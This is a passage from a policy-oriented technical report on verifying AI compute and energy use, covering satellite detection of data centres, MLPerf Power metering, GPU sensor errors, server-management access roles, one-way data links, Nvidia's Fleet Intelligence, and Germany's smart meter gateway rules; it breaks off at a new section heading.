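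An agreement to limit AI development would also require someone to look for undeclared data centres. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch AI hasn't examined, but it would also include any secret cluster.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest data centre outsiders would notice in satellite images draws about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A 10 MW site might occupy only 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers of a kind that normally serve much larger buildings. At 1 MW, the chillers would look like those of a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kW, the whole cluster would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

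The 10 MW limit rests mainly on one test, in which a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample of satellite images and missed all four below it. A program that recognises data centres in selected images could still raise many false alarms across a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown sites, because the buildings can look too generic. Analysts usually start with a clue. For example, Epoch AI found an Amazon site in Mississippi after reading which county it was in, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

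An electricity company's records could help identify data centres. A data centre draws power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night, so a steady 10 MW load would stand out. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The company could list customers with large, steady loads, and satellite images could then rule out the mills and hospitals. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which was probably an undercount. Distinguishing AI training from other computing would require much more detailed readings from a meter at the data centre's supply.

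The utility also has to cooperate, which a verifier can't expect in a country that is hiding a cluster. The utility's records also leave out on-site generation, which is becoming common even among companies that aren't hiding anything. At least three of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will use gas plants on the premises, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest proposed AI campuses would run entirely off the grid. Gas turbines are fairly easy to photograph, though, so satellite analysts can look for them where the utility's records are incomplete.

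An operator could defeat several of these methods at once by hiding a cluster, for example underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, or about 10 to 100 MW. They use sales records to set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced most AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. If each drew as much power as an H100, a cluster of all of them would need about 1 GW, and a site that large would be very hard to hide.

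### Testing what an operator declares

At a known site, outside evidence can expose a large lie about power use but not a modest one. The operator in the earlier example had computing equipment rated at 150 MW that drew 100 MW on average. Suppose an analyst counts the cooling units and correctly estimates the capacity at 150 MW. Given the factor of 1.4, the analyst could only conclude that the capacity is between 107 and 210 MW. Epoch AI says that AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so the computers' average draw could be anywhere from 64 to 168 MW.

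If the operator hid a fifth of its energy use and declared an average of 80 MW, the analyst would have no reason to object. If it declared 40 MW, the figure would be suspicious enough for the verifier to ask for the electricity bills or an inspection. It would not prove that the declaration was false, because the cooling estimate could be wrong or the operator might have installed cooling for chips that had not arrived.

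## Measuring a cluster's energy by agreed rules: the MLPerf Power benchmark

To check a declaration more closely than satellite images allow, a verifier needs readings from meters on the equipment. The verifier and the operator must agree on where to connect the meters, when to start and stop measuring, and what to do about parts that nobody can meter. Companies that build AI computers have already agreed on rules for this in a benchmark called MLPerf Power.

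MLPerf is a set of standard tasks, such as fine-tuning a particular language model, on which companies compare the speed of their systems. The industry consortium MLCommons runs it. MLPerf Power adds rules for measuring the energy that each task takes, which more than 20 organisations helped write. The paper *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,841 results from 60 systems. Each company measures its own machines and submits the readings, so its competitors can examine the figures without access to the equipment.

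### Metering a few servers

The inference rules are stricter because most inference entries involve only a few servers. The company has to use a power analyser, a precise laboratory meter, from a list approved by the benchmarking organisation SPEC. The server's supply cable runs through the analyser. According to MLCommons' *Power Measurement*, a basic model costs around $3,000. SPEC's *PTDaemon® Interface* forbids current sensors outside the analyser, which would add their own error.

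A separate computer, called the director, synchronises its clock with the server's and then collects the analyser's readings. The server first runs the task once to find the highest current and voltage, and the company sets the analyser to a fixed range that suits these peaks before the run that counts. The range matters because part of an analyser's error depends on it. One laboratory model, for example, has an error of 0.07 percent of the reading plus 0.04 percent of the range. With a range of 4,000 W and a load of 1,000 W, the error comes to 2.3 W.

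The server's software records when the task starts and ends, and only the readings between those times count. The measurement must last at least 60 seconds, so a shorter task is repeated until it reaches that minimum.

### Metering a large cluster

Putting an analyser on every server in a cluster with thousands of GPUs is impractical, so for training, MLPerf Power accepts the company's own telemetry, from sensors in the servers or in the power distribution units (PDUs) that feed them. A PDU reading counts only if every server on that PDU takes part in the run. The company has to document how accurate its sensors are. Software then takes the start and stop times from the training log and adds up each server's energy between them, including the energy of the switches that connect the servers.

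This works only if the clocks agree. In *Green500*, Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026) measured an 80-server cluster at the Swiss university EPFL with four external meters. The meters could not reach a time server, and two ran about two seconds behind the others. The researchers later aligned the readings by matching small fluctuations in the mains frequency, which are identical on every cable. In a two-minute run, an uncorrected two-second error would put almost 2 percent of the run outside the counted period.

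Network switches are harder to meter than servers. Many have no good power sensor, and cloud companies don't want competitors to learn how they lay out their networks. MLPerf Power lets a company estimate the switches' power if it explains its method. The Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, also allows estimates, but TOP500's rules require these to be an upper bound based on the hardware's maximum rated power. That rule would suit a verifier better because an operator could not use an estimate to understate its energy use.

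MLPerf Power leaves out storage servers, data preparation before training, and the building's cooling. It also doesn't use PUE, partly because reviewers have no practical way to check a company's claimed PUE. Richart and colleagues also list PUE among the figures that companies simply declare. Leaving out the building's cooling favours liquid-cooled systems, because the fans inside an air-cooled server count towards its energy but the pumps and chillers that serve a liquid-cooled one do not.

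A committee of specialists checks that each entry's documents are complete and that its power figures are plausible for the hardware and the task. MLCommons then publishes the accepted entries with their logs, and competitors have an incentive to look for mistakes in them. This review is good at catching careless errors but weaker against deception, because a company could forge the telemetry from a large cluster and make the logs agree with it. The result also covers only a standard task that the company chose to run, so it does not measure the cluster's energy use during the rest of the year.

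### Results for training and inference

MLCommons published its first energy results for training in June 2024 (Kanter, 2024, *Congratulations to MLPerf Training on new benchmarks, results and power measurement*). Only 12 of the results that Tschand and colleagues analysed were for training. In the June 2024 round, the data centre company Firmus reported 46.6 megajoules, or 12.9 kWh, for a run on 512 GPUs that lasted just over two minutes. The average power was 369 kW, or about 720 W per GPU, including its share of the server and network.

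The network accounted for about 16 percent of the power delivered to the equipment in that run. In two smaller runs with different tasks, Firmus gave the same network power, 2.013 kW per server, although the servers' own power differed by more than a third, so the network figure looks like a fixed estimate. The result also depends on whether energy is measured as alternating current (AC), which the grid supplies, or direct current (DC), which the chips use. Firmus' *MLPerf® Training V4.0* gives 5.67 megajoules AC and 5.52 DC for the same eight-GPU run, a difference of 2.7 percent that comes from conversion losses.

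In the 2025 training round, Lenovo was the only company to submit energy figures. In *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, Genkina reported that fine-tuning a language model on two GPUs used 6.11 gigajoules. A server drawing 3 kW would take more than three weeks to use that much energy, so the correct unit is almost certainly megajoules, which would make the total 1.7 kWh.

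For inference, Tschand and colleagues report 111.4 joules per answer from Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The benchmark counted tokens, the word fragments that a model produces, and the researchers assumed that a typical answer had 292 of them, which gives about 0.38 joules per token. An answer twice as long would take roughly twice the energy.

These energy results come from older hardware. MLCommons has since published newer rounds, including Training v6.0, announced in June (MLCommons, 2026). A company can also change its result by adjusting its cluster's settings. On the EPFL cluster, limiting each GPU to 500 W instead of 700 W cut the energy for the same calculation from 31.2 to 24.8 kWh and reduced performance by only 2 percent. EPFL entered the 500 W result in the efficiency ranking and the 700 W result in the speed ranking.

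### An external meter, a server sensor and a GPU counter

Three kinds of instrument can measure the power of an AI server. An external meter measures the power entering through the cable, the server's own sensor measures power inside the case, and a counter built into each GPU measures the power of its circuit board. The built-in sensors cost nothing extra. Herrlin (2021) explains in *Accessing Onboard Server Sensors for Energy Efficiency in Data Centers* that any server sold under the US efficiency label ENERGY STAR must make its input power readable over a network.

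Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated analyser to a server with four Nvidia H100 GPUs and compared its readings with those of the server's internal counters. When the server was idle, the analyser recorded 783 W more than the GPU, processor and memory counters combined. The gap grew to 941 W under a heavy processor and memory load. A single GPU training small models drew only 146 to 305 W, far less than the power the counters missed.

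Server sensors come closer to the meter, but their errors vary by model. According to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), tests during product development found the built-in sensors accurate to within 5 percent on the supercomputer Frontier and within 1 percent on a newer system. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) compared the sensors in Meta's rack power supplies with an oscilloscope and with meters on the panels that feed several racks. The power supplies always read too high, probably because their designers wanted to avoid overloads. Meta now corrects for this by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which matches the panel meters well.

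*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) is the most thorough test of GPU counters, covering more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's documentation gave the error as ±5 W, but where the researchers could attach an external meter, the error was usually within about 5 percent, which is 35 W on a GPU drawing 700 W. The error differed from card to card, even within the same model, so it may partly cancel out across thousands of GPUs, but this is not guaranteed.

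They also found that some GPUs measure their power only part of the time. The A100 updates its reading every 100 milliseconds but averages power over only 25 of them, so it misses 75 percent of the run. The H100's "instant" power reading works the same way, but its default reading is an average over one second. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a processor, the averaging window is only 20 milliseconds, and the "instant" GPU reading includes the processor's power.

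The gaps matter most when the load rises and falls in step with the sampling. When the researchers switched an A100's load on and off every 100 milliseconds, the energy error varied from run to run with a standard deviation of up to 30 percent. Across nine ordinary programs on two GPU models, running each program once and adding up the readings gave an average error of 39 percent. Repeating the programs, inserting short delays and discarding the first readings reduced the average error to 5 percent. Over a month of training, the samples would fall on so many different moments that the gaps should matter much less than the sensor's own 5 percent error.

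The software that reads the counter can add errors too. Kocher and colleagues asked for ten readings a second through Nvidia's standard command-line tool. In 39 percent of the training passes they measured, which lasted about 12 seconds on average, they got ten readings or fewer. The problem went away when they used the underlying software library directly. Yang and colleagues found that a driver update could change the averaging period on some GPUs from one second to a tenth of a second. A verifier would therefore need to know the driver version to interpret old logs.

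### What the counters leave out in one rack

Ardestani and colleagues published Meta's planned power for a rack of 36 GB200 GPUs in a 150 MW data centre, along with its allowances for networking, supporting servers and cooling. Adding these up gives the power that a meter at each level would record for one rack at full load:

| Equipment | Adds (kW) | Running total (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 34.6 | 34.6 |
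| Processors and their memory | 3.6 | 38.2 |
| Switch chips, network cards, storage, fans and losses in the rack | 17.8 | 56.0 |
| Liquid-cooling units beside the rack | 1.6 | 57.6 |
| Share of the network that links the racks | 5.5 | 63.1 |
| Share of storage and other supporting servers | 5.6 | 68.7 |
| Share of the building's cooling | 7.6 | 76.3 |

The GPU counters would cover only 45 percent of the final total. Their 5 percent error amounts to 1.7 kW, but they leave out 21.4 kW used elsewhere in the rack and 20.3 kW used elsewhere in the building. A more accurate GPU sensor would hardly reduce this gap. The site meter's 1 percent error would be only 0.8 kW per rack, and that meter would also record transformer losses, which the table leaves out.

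Multiplying the GPU readings by 2.2, the ratio of 76.3 to 34.6, would correct them only for this design at full load. If the GPUs drew half as much power and everything else stayed the same, the correct factor would be about 3.4. Research that starts from the counters has the same difficulty. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded only GPU and processor power and used a computer model to scale it up to a whole data centre.

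The EPFL measurements show how easily the boundary can shift. In 2024, the PDUs measured an average of 274 kW for a full-power run. In 2025, external meters measured 292 kW, 6 percent more, for the same test on the same number of servers. One reason was that the external meters sat further upstream and also recorded cooling fans and another server group's network equipment. A verifier who didn't know this might suspect the operator of hiding something in 2024.

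### What an auditor's statement covers

Companies that publish their annual energy use often pay an accounting or engineering firm to examine the figure. The firm issues a statement with the figure, the period it covers and the rules the company used to calculate it. The figure is usually a total for the whole company, so even if it is correct, readers can't learn from it how much energy one cluster or AI model used.

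Auditors offer two levels of assurance, which are separate from the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits. For limited assurance, the auditor mainly questions staff, looks for unexpected changes and repeats some calculations. The auditor then concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the figure is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers much more evidence, for example by testing how the company collects its data and tracing a sample of figures back to bills and meter records. The auditor can then state that the figure is correct in all material respects, though this is still not a guarantee.

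"Material" means large enough to affect a reader's decisions, and the auditor chooses the threshold. Suppose the auditor of the 120 MW site from the earlier examples chose 5 percent. An operator that hid a fifth of its energy use would far exceed that, and an auditor who traced the total back to the electricity bills should notice. An auditor giving limited assurance might miss it if the operator had left out the same share every year. But the operator that improved its energy grade by overstating its computing energy was wrong by less than 5 percent, so an auditor could find that error and still sign the statement.

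Firmus has published one energy claim with outside review and one without. Firmus' *Global leadership* explains that the company measured its servers' power at the power shelves of its racks, and that MLCommons and its other members reviewed the results. This technical review by other companies in the industry was not an auditor's assurance, but it gave outsiders a chance to challenge the figures.

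Firmus also estimated the energy for the whole data centre, and says on its website that MLCommons members did not review this estimate. It gives 3.596 kWh for one eight-GPU run in Singapore, based on a PUE of 1.10, which implies about 3.27 kWh at the server. If the true PUE were 1.3, the value Richart and colleagues use for EPFL's data centre, the run would have taken 4.25 kWh, or 18 percent more than Firmus claimed.

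## Server management accounts that can read, change settings or administer

The cheapest way to give a verifier regular power readings is to use the sensors already in the servers. Operators read these sensors through a small computer inside each server called the baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC has its own processor and network connection and keeps working when the server has crashed or is switched off, so a technician can repair a machine from another building. Giving an outsider an account on the BMC is risky because it can also turn the server off.

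Most modern servers offer access to the controller through Redfish, a standard from the industry association DMTF. As on a website, each part of the server, such as a GPU, a fan or a user account, has its own address, where programs send requests. A GET request reads information, PATCH changes a setting, POST starts an action or creates an item, and DELETE removes an item. DMTF's *Redfish Specification* (2025) sets out the rules.

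Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support* lists what the controller can do on one AI server, the DGX B300. The controller can read the power, temperature and cooling sensors, but it can also cap power, restart the server, change passwords, start the server from a different disk, and replace firmware, the built-in software of each component. A verifier checking energy use needs to read only the power sensors.

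### What each Redfish role can do

Redfish divides access into privileges and bundles the privileges into roles. In plain words, and partly following the documentation of RackHD, an open-source program for managing servers, the five main privileges are:

- Login: sign in and read information
- ConfigureSelf: change one's own account, for example its password
- ConfigureComponents: change the parts that the controller manages
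- ConfigureManager: change the management controller's own settings
- ConfigureUsers: change other people's accounts

There are three standard roles, which Lenovo's *GET – Role properties* sets out. ReadOnly has Login and ConfigureSelf, Operator adds ConfigureComponents, and Administrator has all five. (The Operator role is for technicians who run servers from day to day. It has no connection with the operator in the sense of the company that a verifier checks.) The roles translate into tasks roughly as follows:

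| Task | Privilege | ReadOnly | Operator | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a power sensor | Login | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set a power cap | ConfigureComponents or ConfigureManager | No | Varies | Yes |
| Restart a server | ConfigureComponents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Create an account | ConfigureUsers | No | No | Yes |
| Replace firmware | ConfigureComponents or ConfigureManager | No | Varies | Yes |

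DMTF publishes a registry that matches each type of request to a privilege, and OpenBMC, open-source software for management controllers, takes its definitions from that registry. Manufacturers still differ in the details, so a verifier and an operator should test the roles on each server model before relying on them. For example, according to Nvidia's *Redfish API*, the power cap is a setting of the management controller on DGX H100 and H200 servers, but of each GPU on the newer DGX B200. A manufacturer could reasonably let the Operator role change a GPU's settings but reserve the controller's settings for administrators.

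The firmware row matters most. On the DGX B300, a single update service handles the firmware of the management controller, the GPUs and the 12 power supplies. Anyone who can install software of their choice on these parts effectively has administrative rights, whatever their role is called, and might be able to change how the server measures its power. Manufacturers sign their firmware so that servers can reject altered versions. But the B300 also has an option to reinstall the current version or install an older one, and an older one could bring back a flaw that Nvidia had already fixed.

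The ReadOnly role comes closest to a pure read right, but it covers more than an energy check needs. Its holder can usually see which parts a server contains and which firmware versions they run, and an attacker can use those versions to work out which known flaws are still open. DMTF now lists 11 privileges, including separate ones for storage, but none for power readings alone. Some Lenovo servers have finer rights, such as separate permissions to restart a server, manage accounts or clear the event log. These mostly divide up the ability to change things, so they don't help an operator limit what a verifier can read.

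### Where reading and control overlap

The ReadOnly role is useful to a verifier only if it can read the power sensor. In 2023 a user called keker reported on the technical forum Server Fault that a Supermicro server returned an insufficient-privileges error when a read-only account requested its power draw. The same request worked from an administrator account, and servers from HPE and IBM gave the reading to an ordinary user. The case involved IPMI, an older interface that Redfish is replacing. Nobody on the forum replied, so the cause could have been a fault, a setting or a deliberate restriction. An operator with such servers would have to give the verifier an administrator account or find another way to supply the readings.

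On the DGX B200, each GPU has one address, called EnvironmentMetrics, for both its power reading and its power limit. A GET request returns the GPU's present power, temperature and limit, and the total energy it has used. A PATCH request to the same address changes the limit, to anything between 200 and 1,000 W in Nvidia's example. This is safe if the server checks the type of request as well as the address. But if the operator set up a firewall that checked only addresses, a verifier's account with too broad a role could lower the limit and slow the GPU, which can hold up thousands of others in a large training run.

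A verifier could read the GPU's energy total at the beginning and end of a month and subtract to find how much energy it had used, without seeing how its power varied in between. This works only if the counter does not reset during the month.

Nvidia's DPS software has the same overlap because it manages power across a cluster, which requires it to read power and set limits. The example login for DPS in Nvidia's documentation uses the account name "admin". Giving DPS an administrator account would be simple, but it would also allow a bug or an intruder in DPS to change passwords and replace firmware.

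A contributor called spydaNVIDIA proposed a narrower design in April 2026, in pull request 771 to Nvidia's server-management project, Carbide. The DPS agent, the part of the program that communicates with servers, would send its requests to Carbide and identify itself with a digital certificate. Carbide would pass on any GET request, but it would pass on a POST or PATCH request only if its address was on a list of permitted addresses. The example list had four entries: two for switching power profiles on and off, one for creating a group of power settings and one for changing it. Carbide would therefore block requests to restart a server or create an account.

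Other developers on the project weren't satisfied. One of them, poroh, compared the design to giving a program raw access to a database behind a filter. A company using Carbide could add the address for restarting a server to the list by editing a configuration file, and Carbide would not be able to handle the unexpected restart. spydaNVIDIA then replaced the free-form addresses with a fixed set of operations, but poroh still objected that the set was too closely tied to particular server models. He wanted Carbide to offer only the latest power readings and a way to set power limits. The developers were still arguing about this in April.

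Either design could suit an outside check. With an empty list of write addresses, spydaNVIDIA's design would let a verifier read everything without being able to change anything. poroh's design would be safer because Carbide could limit the verifier to power readings it had already collected. In both cases the operator runs Carbide and writes its rules, which protects the operator from the verifier but gives the verifier no extra reason to believe the readings.

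### Why a read-only login is still a risk

A role limits an account only while the controller's software works properly. In 2025 security researchers disclosed serious flaws in widely used management controllers. One let an attacker who could reach a controller over the network bypass its login, and in June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw to its list of those attackers were already exploiting. Others let someone with administrator access install altered firmware, which can remain after a technician wipes the server's disks and reinstalls its software.

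Making the verifier's account read-only does not stop an attacker who can reach a management controller and skip its login. Operators normally keep these controllers on a separate network with no route to the outside, but a verifier who logs in remotely needs such a route. Anyone who broke into the verifier's computer could then use that route too. With eight GPUs in each server, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 controllers, and a single one with outdated firmware might be enough to let an intruder in.

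Someone who controls a server's management controller can do much more damage than falsifying a power reading. They can restart the server from their own disk image, and may then be able to reach the model and data the server was using. An operator that agreed only to read access could therefore accidentally give a stranger administrative access.

Even the seemingly harmless ConfigureSelf privilege would let an intruder who stole the verifier's password change it and lock the verifier out. The operator might then get the blame for the missing readings.

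### Getting readings out without a login

The operator can avoid most of these risks by sending the readings out, so that the verifier never needs to log in to a server. The operator's program collects readings from all the controllers and copies the agreed ones to a separate computer, where the verifier can read them. An intruder on that computer could see or delete the copies but would have no account on any server.

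According to DMTF's *Redfish Telemetry White Paper* (2022), an administrator can define a Redfish report that contains only chosen measurements, such as each server's power, and have the controller send it regularly to subscribers. But the operator can stop the reports by switching off one service, so an agreement would need to specify how long a gap the verifier will accept and what happens after a longer one.

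The verifier should also ask where each number comes from. In Redfish, a reading can come directly from a physical sensor, or the controller can calculate it from other readings. Redfish calls a calculated reading "synthesized", and the manufacturer doesn't have to state the calculation. The standard has fields for a measurement's accuracy, the interval between updates and any correction users should apply, but manufacturers may leave them out. Without this information, a verifier can't tell whether a server's power figure is a measurement or an estimate.

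A one-way network link, often called a data diode, gives the operator stronger protection. One common type is an optical fibre with only a light source at the operator's end and only a detector at the verifier's end. No software flaw can let the verifier send a command back through it, because the link has no hardware for sending light in that direction. But the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to number the messages to let the receiver spot gaps, and may send each one more than once.

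A data diode does not stop secrets from leaving the cluster, because an insider could hide other data among the power readings. The operator can reduce this risk by fixing the format of the messages and limiting the speed of the link. If each reading is 16 bytes, sending one per second from each of 12,500 servers takes 200 kilobytes a second, or about 17 gigabytes a day. Sending a single total for the whole cluster each second would take only 1.4 megabytes a day, which leaves much less room to hide other data.

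Sometimes a verifier will still have to log in, for example to check a server's settings during an inspection. Short-lived credentials limit the damage if someone steals them. The operator could issue a read-only certificate that works for one inspector for one hour. For convenience, Nvidia's DPS keeps its sessions with the controllers open for a long time, which is reasonable for software that sets power limits all day, but an outside inspector does not need such long sessions. Short-lived credentials would not help against a flaw that lets an attacker skip the login.

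Both sides should also keep a log of every request and reading. If the only copy is on the server, someone with the right to clear the event log can erase it. Each entry could include a cryptographic hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. If the operator and the verifier each hold a copy of the log and regularly compare the latest hash, neither can rewrite past entries without the other noticing. If a server shut down during an inspection, the log could help settle whether the inspector had sent the shutdown command. It could not prove that a power reading was true when the operator first recorded it.

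### Nvidia's monitoring service and the dispute over kill switches

Nvidia already runs a service that collects power readings from other companies' clusters. It announced the service in December 2025 as optional software for customers who want to monitor all their GPUs, and made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs an agent on each server. The agent sends power, temperature, errors and other telemetry to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view it on a dashboard and download reports.

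Nvidia says the agent is read-only and cannot change how a GPU is configured. Customers can partly check this, because Nvidia publishes the agent's source code and lets them save a sample of its output locally before sending anything. They would need to check again after each update, since the agent runs on their own servers and a new version could behave differently.

The emphasis on reading comes from an argument about "kill switches", hidden or built-in controls that would let someone disable a chip from afar. In 2025 a US lawmaker proposed making AI chips verify their location and not start up in certain circumstances, to prevent smuggling to China, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. That summer a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, as reported in MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*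 (2025), amid Chinese suspicions that the company already had too much control over them.

Nvidia said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the encrypted messages. Researchers found flaws in it that could let others tamper with the system. Nvidia argues that a control built into every chip is a single weak point that attackers will look for, whoever was meant to use it.

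This is a strong argument against giving a verifier control rights, but it does not rule out read rights. A chip that only reports its location or power use does not affect the customer's work. If the same chip stopped running whenever a report was missing, whoever received the reports could halt it. People tend to confuse the two proposals because the same equipment could serve both.

Congress is now close to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would make chipmakers track advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The draft's methods are inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite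 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The US chip industry's association had called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Congressman Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package.

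Fleet Intelligence was at first voluntary, and *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* (Jacobs) pointed out that a voluntary service would do little against smuggling because operators could decline it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, and said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that a sales executive at one of Nvidia's partners in Malaysia called the new American rules another hurdle but said his company would install the tool if it helped customers get approval for their GPUs.

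The service is useful for an energy check mainly because it shows that many operators will accept read-only monitoring by an outsider. The readings go to Nvidia and its customer, so a regulator would have to get them from one of the two. Nvidia also sells the chips it would be reporting on, and because it is an American company, its cloud would be a poor neutral platform for an agreement between the United States and China. Nvidia's original announcement described the telemetry as "customer managed and customizable", which is reassuring for an operator, but a verifier would want to know what the customer had left out.

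### Telemetry that the operator can forge

Fleet Intelligence includes a check against tampering. Every day, or on request, a GPU produces a signed record of its firmware and configuration, and Nvidia compares it with the expected values. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia describes the signatures only as part of these checks and does not say they cover the power readings. Even if a GPU with genuine firmware reports its power correctly, other software on the operator's server could change the number before it reaches the verifier.

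The same weakness affects every method that passes readings through the operator's machines, including the copied feed and the one-way link. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) considers cases where the GPU itself is untrustworthy, as well as the server. The paper measures how the GPU's timing and memory behave during computing tasks, without relying on the manufacturer's counters. The results give statistical signs that a GPU is busy but do not measure its energy use.

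Genuine telemetry would be very informative. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine signals once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. They used these recordings to build a program that distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the samples that contained no training. At that rate, roughly 300 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 running only inference would look like they were training at any given time. The verifier could reduce these false alarms by making the program less sensitive, but the program would then miss more real training.

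The researchers also tested training that they had disguised as other work. In the hardest case, the program detected only 43 percent of this training when the disguise was new to it. It detected at least 99.6 percent when several GPUs, up to eight, trained a model together. This is encouraging for a verifier because training large models takes thousands of GPUs, though the result may not hold at that scale.

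All these rates assume that the operator has not falsified the readings. Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for using their program against an operator that controls its own hardware:

- The monitoring program must read the counters by a route that the operator's other software cannot alter.
- A key inside the hardware must sign the readings, with protection against the operator sending old ones again.
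- The hardware must confirm that the monitoring program is the approved version, so that the operator can't substitute one that labels everything as inference.

Software alone can't meet these conditions, because the operator can replace the software. Until chips have the necessary protections and a verifier has reason to trust them, telemetry from a hostile operator is more detailed than the operator's own statement but no more reliable.

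The verifier can still compare the servers' readings with a trusted meter. Suppose the computing equipment in the earlier example draws 100 MW and the operator lowers every server's reading by a fifth. The readings would add up to about 80 MW, while the meter on the cables feeding the equipment would show 100. Sensor errors of around 5 percent and losses in the cables could not explain the difference. But the operator could keep the total correct and change only when the energy appears to be used, by replacing the readings from a training run with a recording of inference that used the same energy. A monthly total from the trusted meter would match these forged readings. The verifier would need to compare the two sets of readings second by second to expose the forgery.

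## Who may read the meter and who may cut the power: Germany and Texas

Electricity companies have run meters on other people's property for more than a century. The customer owns the building and the equipment in it, someone else usually owns the meter, and the company that sends the bill normally can't operate the customer's equipment. An AI verifier would need much the same arrangement. Germany has unusually detailed rules on who may read such a meter, and Texas has passed a law on who may make a large data centre use less power.

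### The German smart meter gateway

A smart meter gateway is a small communication unit that joins three networks: one for a customer's electricity meters, one for the customer's own displays and devices, and one that leads to outside companies. Most of Germany's gateways serve homes and small businesses. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) sets the security requirements in its *Protection Profile for a Smart Meter Gateway (SMGW-PP)* (2024), which manufacturers follow to get their gateways certified.

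The German rules give each party a different kind of access:

- The consumer can read their own data and a log of what the gateway has sent to whom.
- The gateway administrator configures the gateway, updates its software and manages its keys, but may not read the consumption data or the consumer's log.
- An authorised outside recipient, such as the electricity supplier or the grid operator, receives the readings it is entitled to and cannot change the gateway's settings.

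The recipient therefore has a read right. The administrator has an administrative right but cannot read everything, unlike administrators in most computer systems, including servers that use the Redfish roles.

The administrator still has a lot of power because it installs the profiles that determine which recipient gets which readings. If it added a recipient with no right to the data, the consumer could find the transmissions in the log, but only by checking it. BSI therefore also sets minimum security measures for administrators, in *TR-03109-6*. A company can show that it meets them by getting certified under ISO 27001, an international information security standard.

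### From the meter to the recipient

Suppose a supplier charges a bakery a different price every 15 minutes. The meter sends its reading to the gateway over a protected local link, and the gateway timestamps and stores it. This supplier's profile specifies 15-minute readings. A supplier that charges a single fixed price might receive only a monthly total.

The gateway encrypts the reading so that only the supplier can open it. It also signs the message with a secret key held in a separate security module, which can be a chip like the one in a bank card. The supplier can then check that the message came from this gateway and that nobody has altered it. BSI (2014) specified separate message formats for the encryption and the signature.

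The message then travels through an encrypted connection, which protects it only as far as the next computer. The reading itself stays encrypted until the supplier decrypts it. If the message passes through the administrator's server, the administrator can forward it but can't read it.

Some recipients, such as a grid operator checking the load on a street's cables, need a reading but not the customer's name. The gateway can replace the customer's identity with a pseudonym and send the reading through the administrator, encrypted so that the administrator cannot read it. The administrator checks the gateway's signature to confirm that the reading is genuine, then removes the signature so that the grid operator cannot tell which gateway sent the reading.

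The timing of messages can reveal information even when their contents are encrypted. If a gateway sent a message whenever consumption jumped, an eavesdropper could work out when a bakery switched on its ovens. The protection profile's "communication concealing" requirement is meant to stop outsiders from learning personal information from the frequency or size of messages.

The gateway also opens every external connection itself and accepts none from outside. Only the administrator can send it a signed wake-up message asking it to call back. An intruder therefore has no login page to attack, which avoids much of the risk of giving a verifier an account on a server's management controller.

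A signature does not prove that the meter measured correctly. If the bakery ran a cable around its meter, the gateway would sign a reading that was too low, and that reading would pass every later check. Germany relies on calibration law, sealed meters and the threat of prosecution to prevent this.

### A separate route for commands

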